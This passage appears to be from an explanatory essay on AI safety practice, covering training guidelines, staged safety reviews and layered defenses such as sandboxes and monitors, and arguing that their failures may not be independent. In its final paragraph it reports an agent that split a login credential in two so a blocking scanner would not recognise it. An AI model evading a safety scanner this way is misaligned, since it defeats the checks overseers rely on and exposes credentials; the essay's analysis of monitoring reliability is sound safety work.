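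The guidelines cover training but not the release of finished systems. According to the Indian Express, developers would, among other measures, check training tasks for opportunities to cheat, attack their own sandboxes to find weaknesses, keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions, and run live monitors that can pause training automatically. These are sensible responses to the Hugging Face incident. None of them provides a failure rate over a stated amount of use, though the records would be a good start towards calculating one.

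By November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had begun using safety cases and required a safety review before a system could move from research to internal use and then to public release. It also favoured training its most advanced systems without live internet access, and it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards. This approach combines both positions, because the stages let OpenAI find and repair mild failures, while the isolation is meant to prevent severe ones.

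OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. How much the layers add depends on whether they fail independently. If a sandbox and a monitor each miss one dangerous action in 100, together they miss one in 10,000 if their failures are unrelated, but still one in 100 if the same actions defeat both. An agent that looks for ways around obstacles makes shared failures more likely. OpenAI reports that after a scanner blocked its long-running agent for using a login credential, the agent split the credential in two so that the scanner wouldn't recognise it. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of AI components without evidence that they fail independently. To supply that evidence, a developer would have to report how many dangerous actions it had tried against all its layers together and how many got through.
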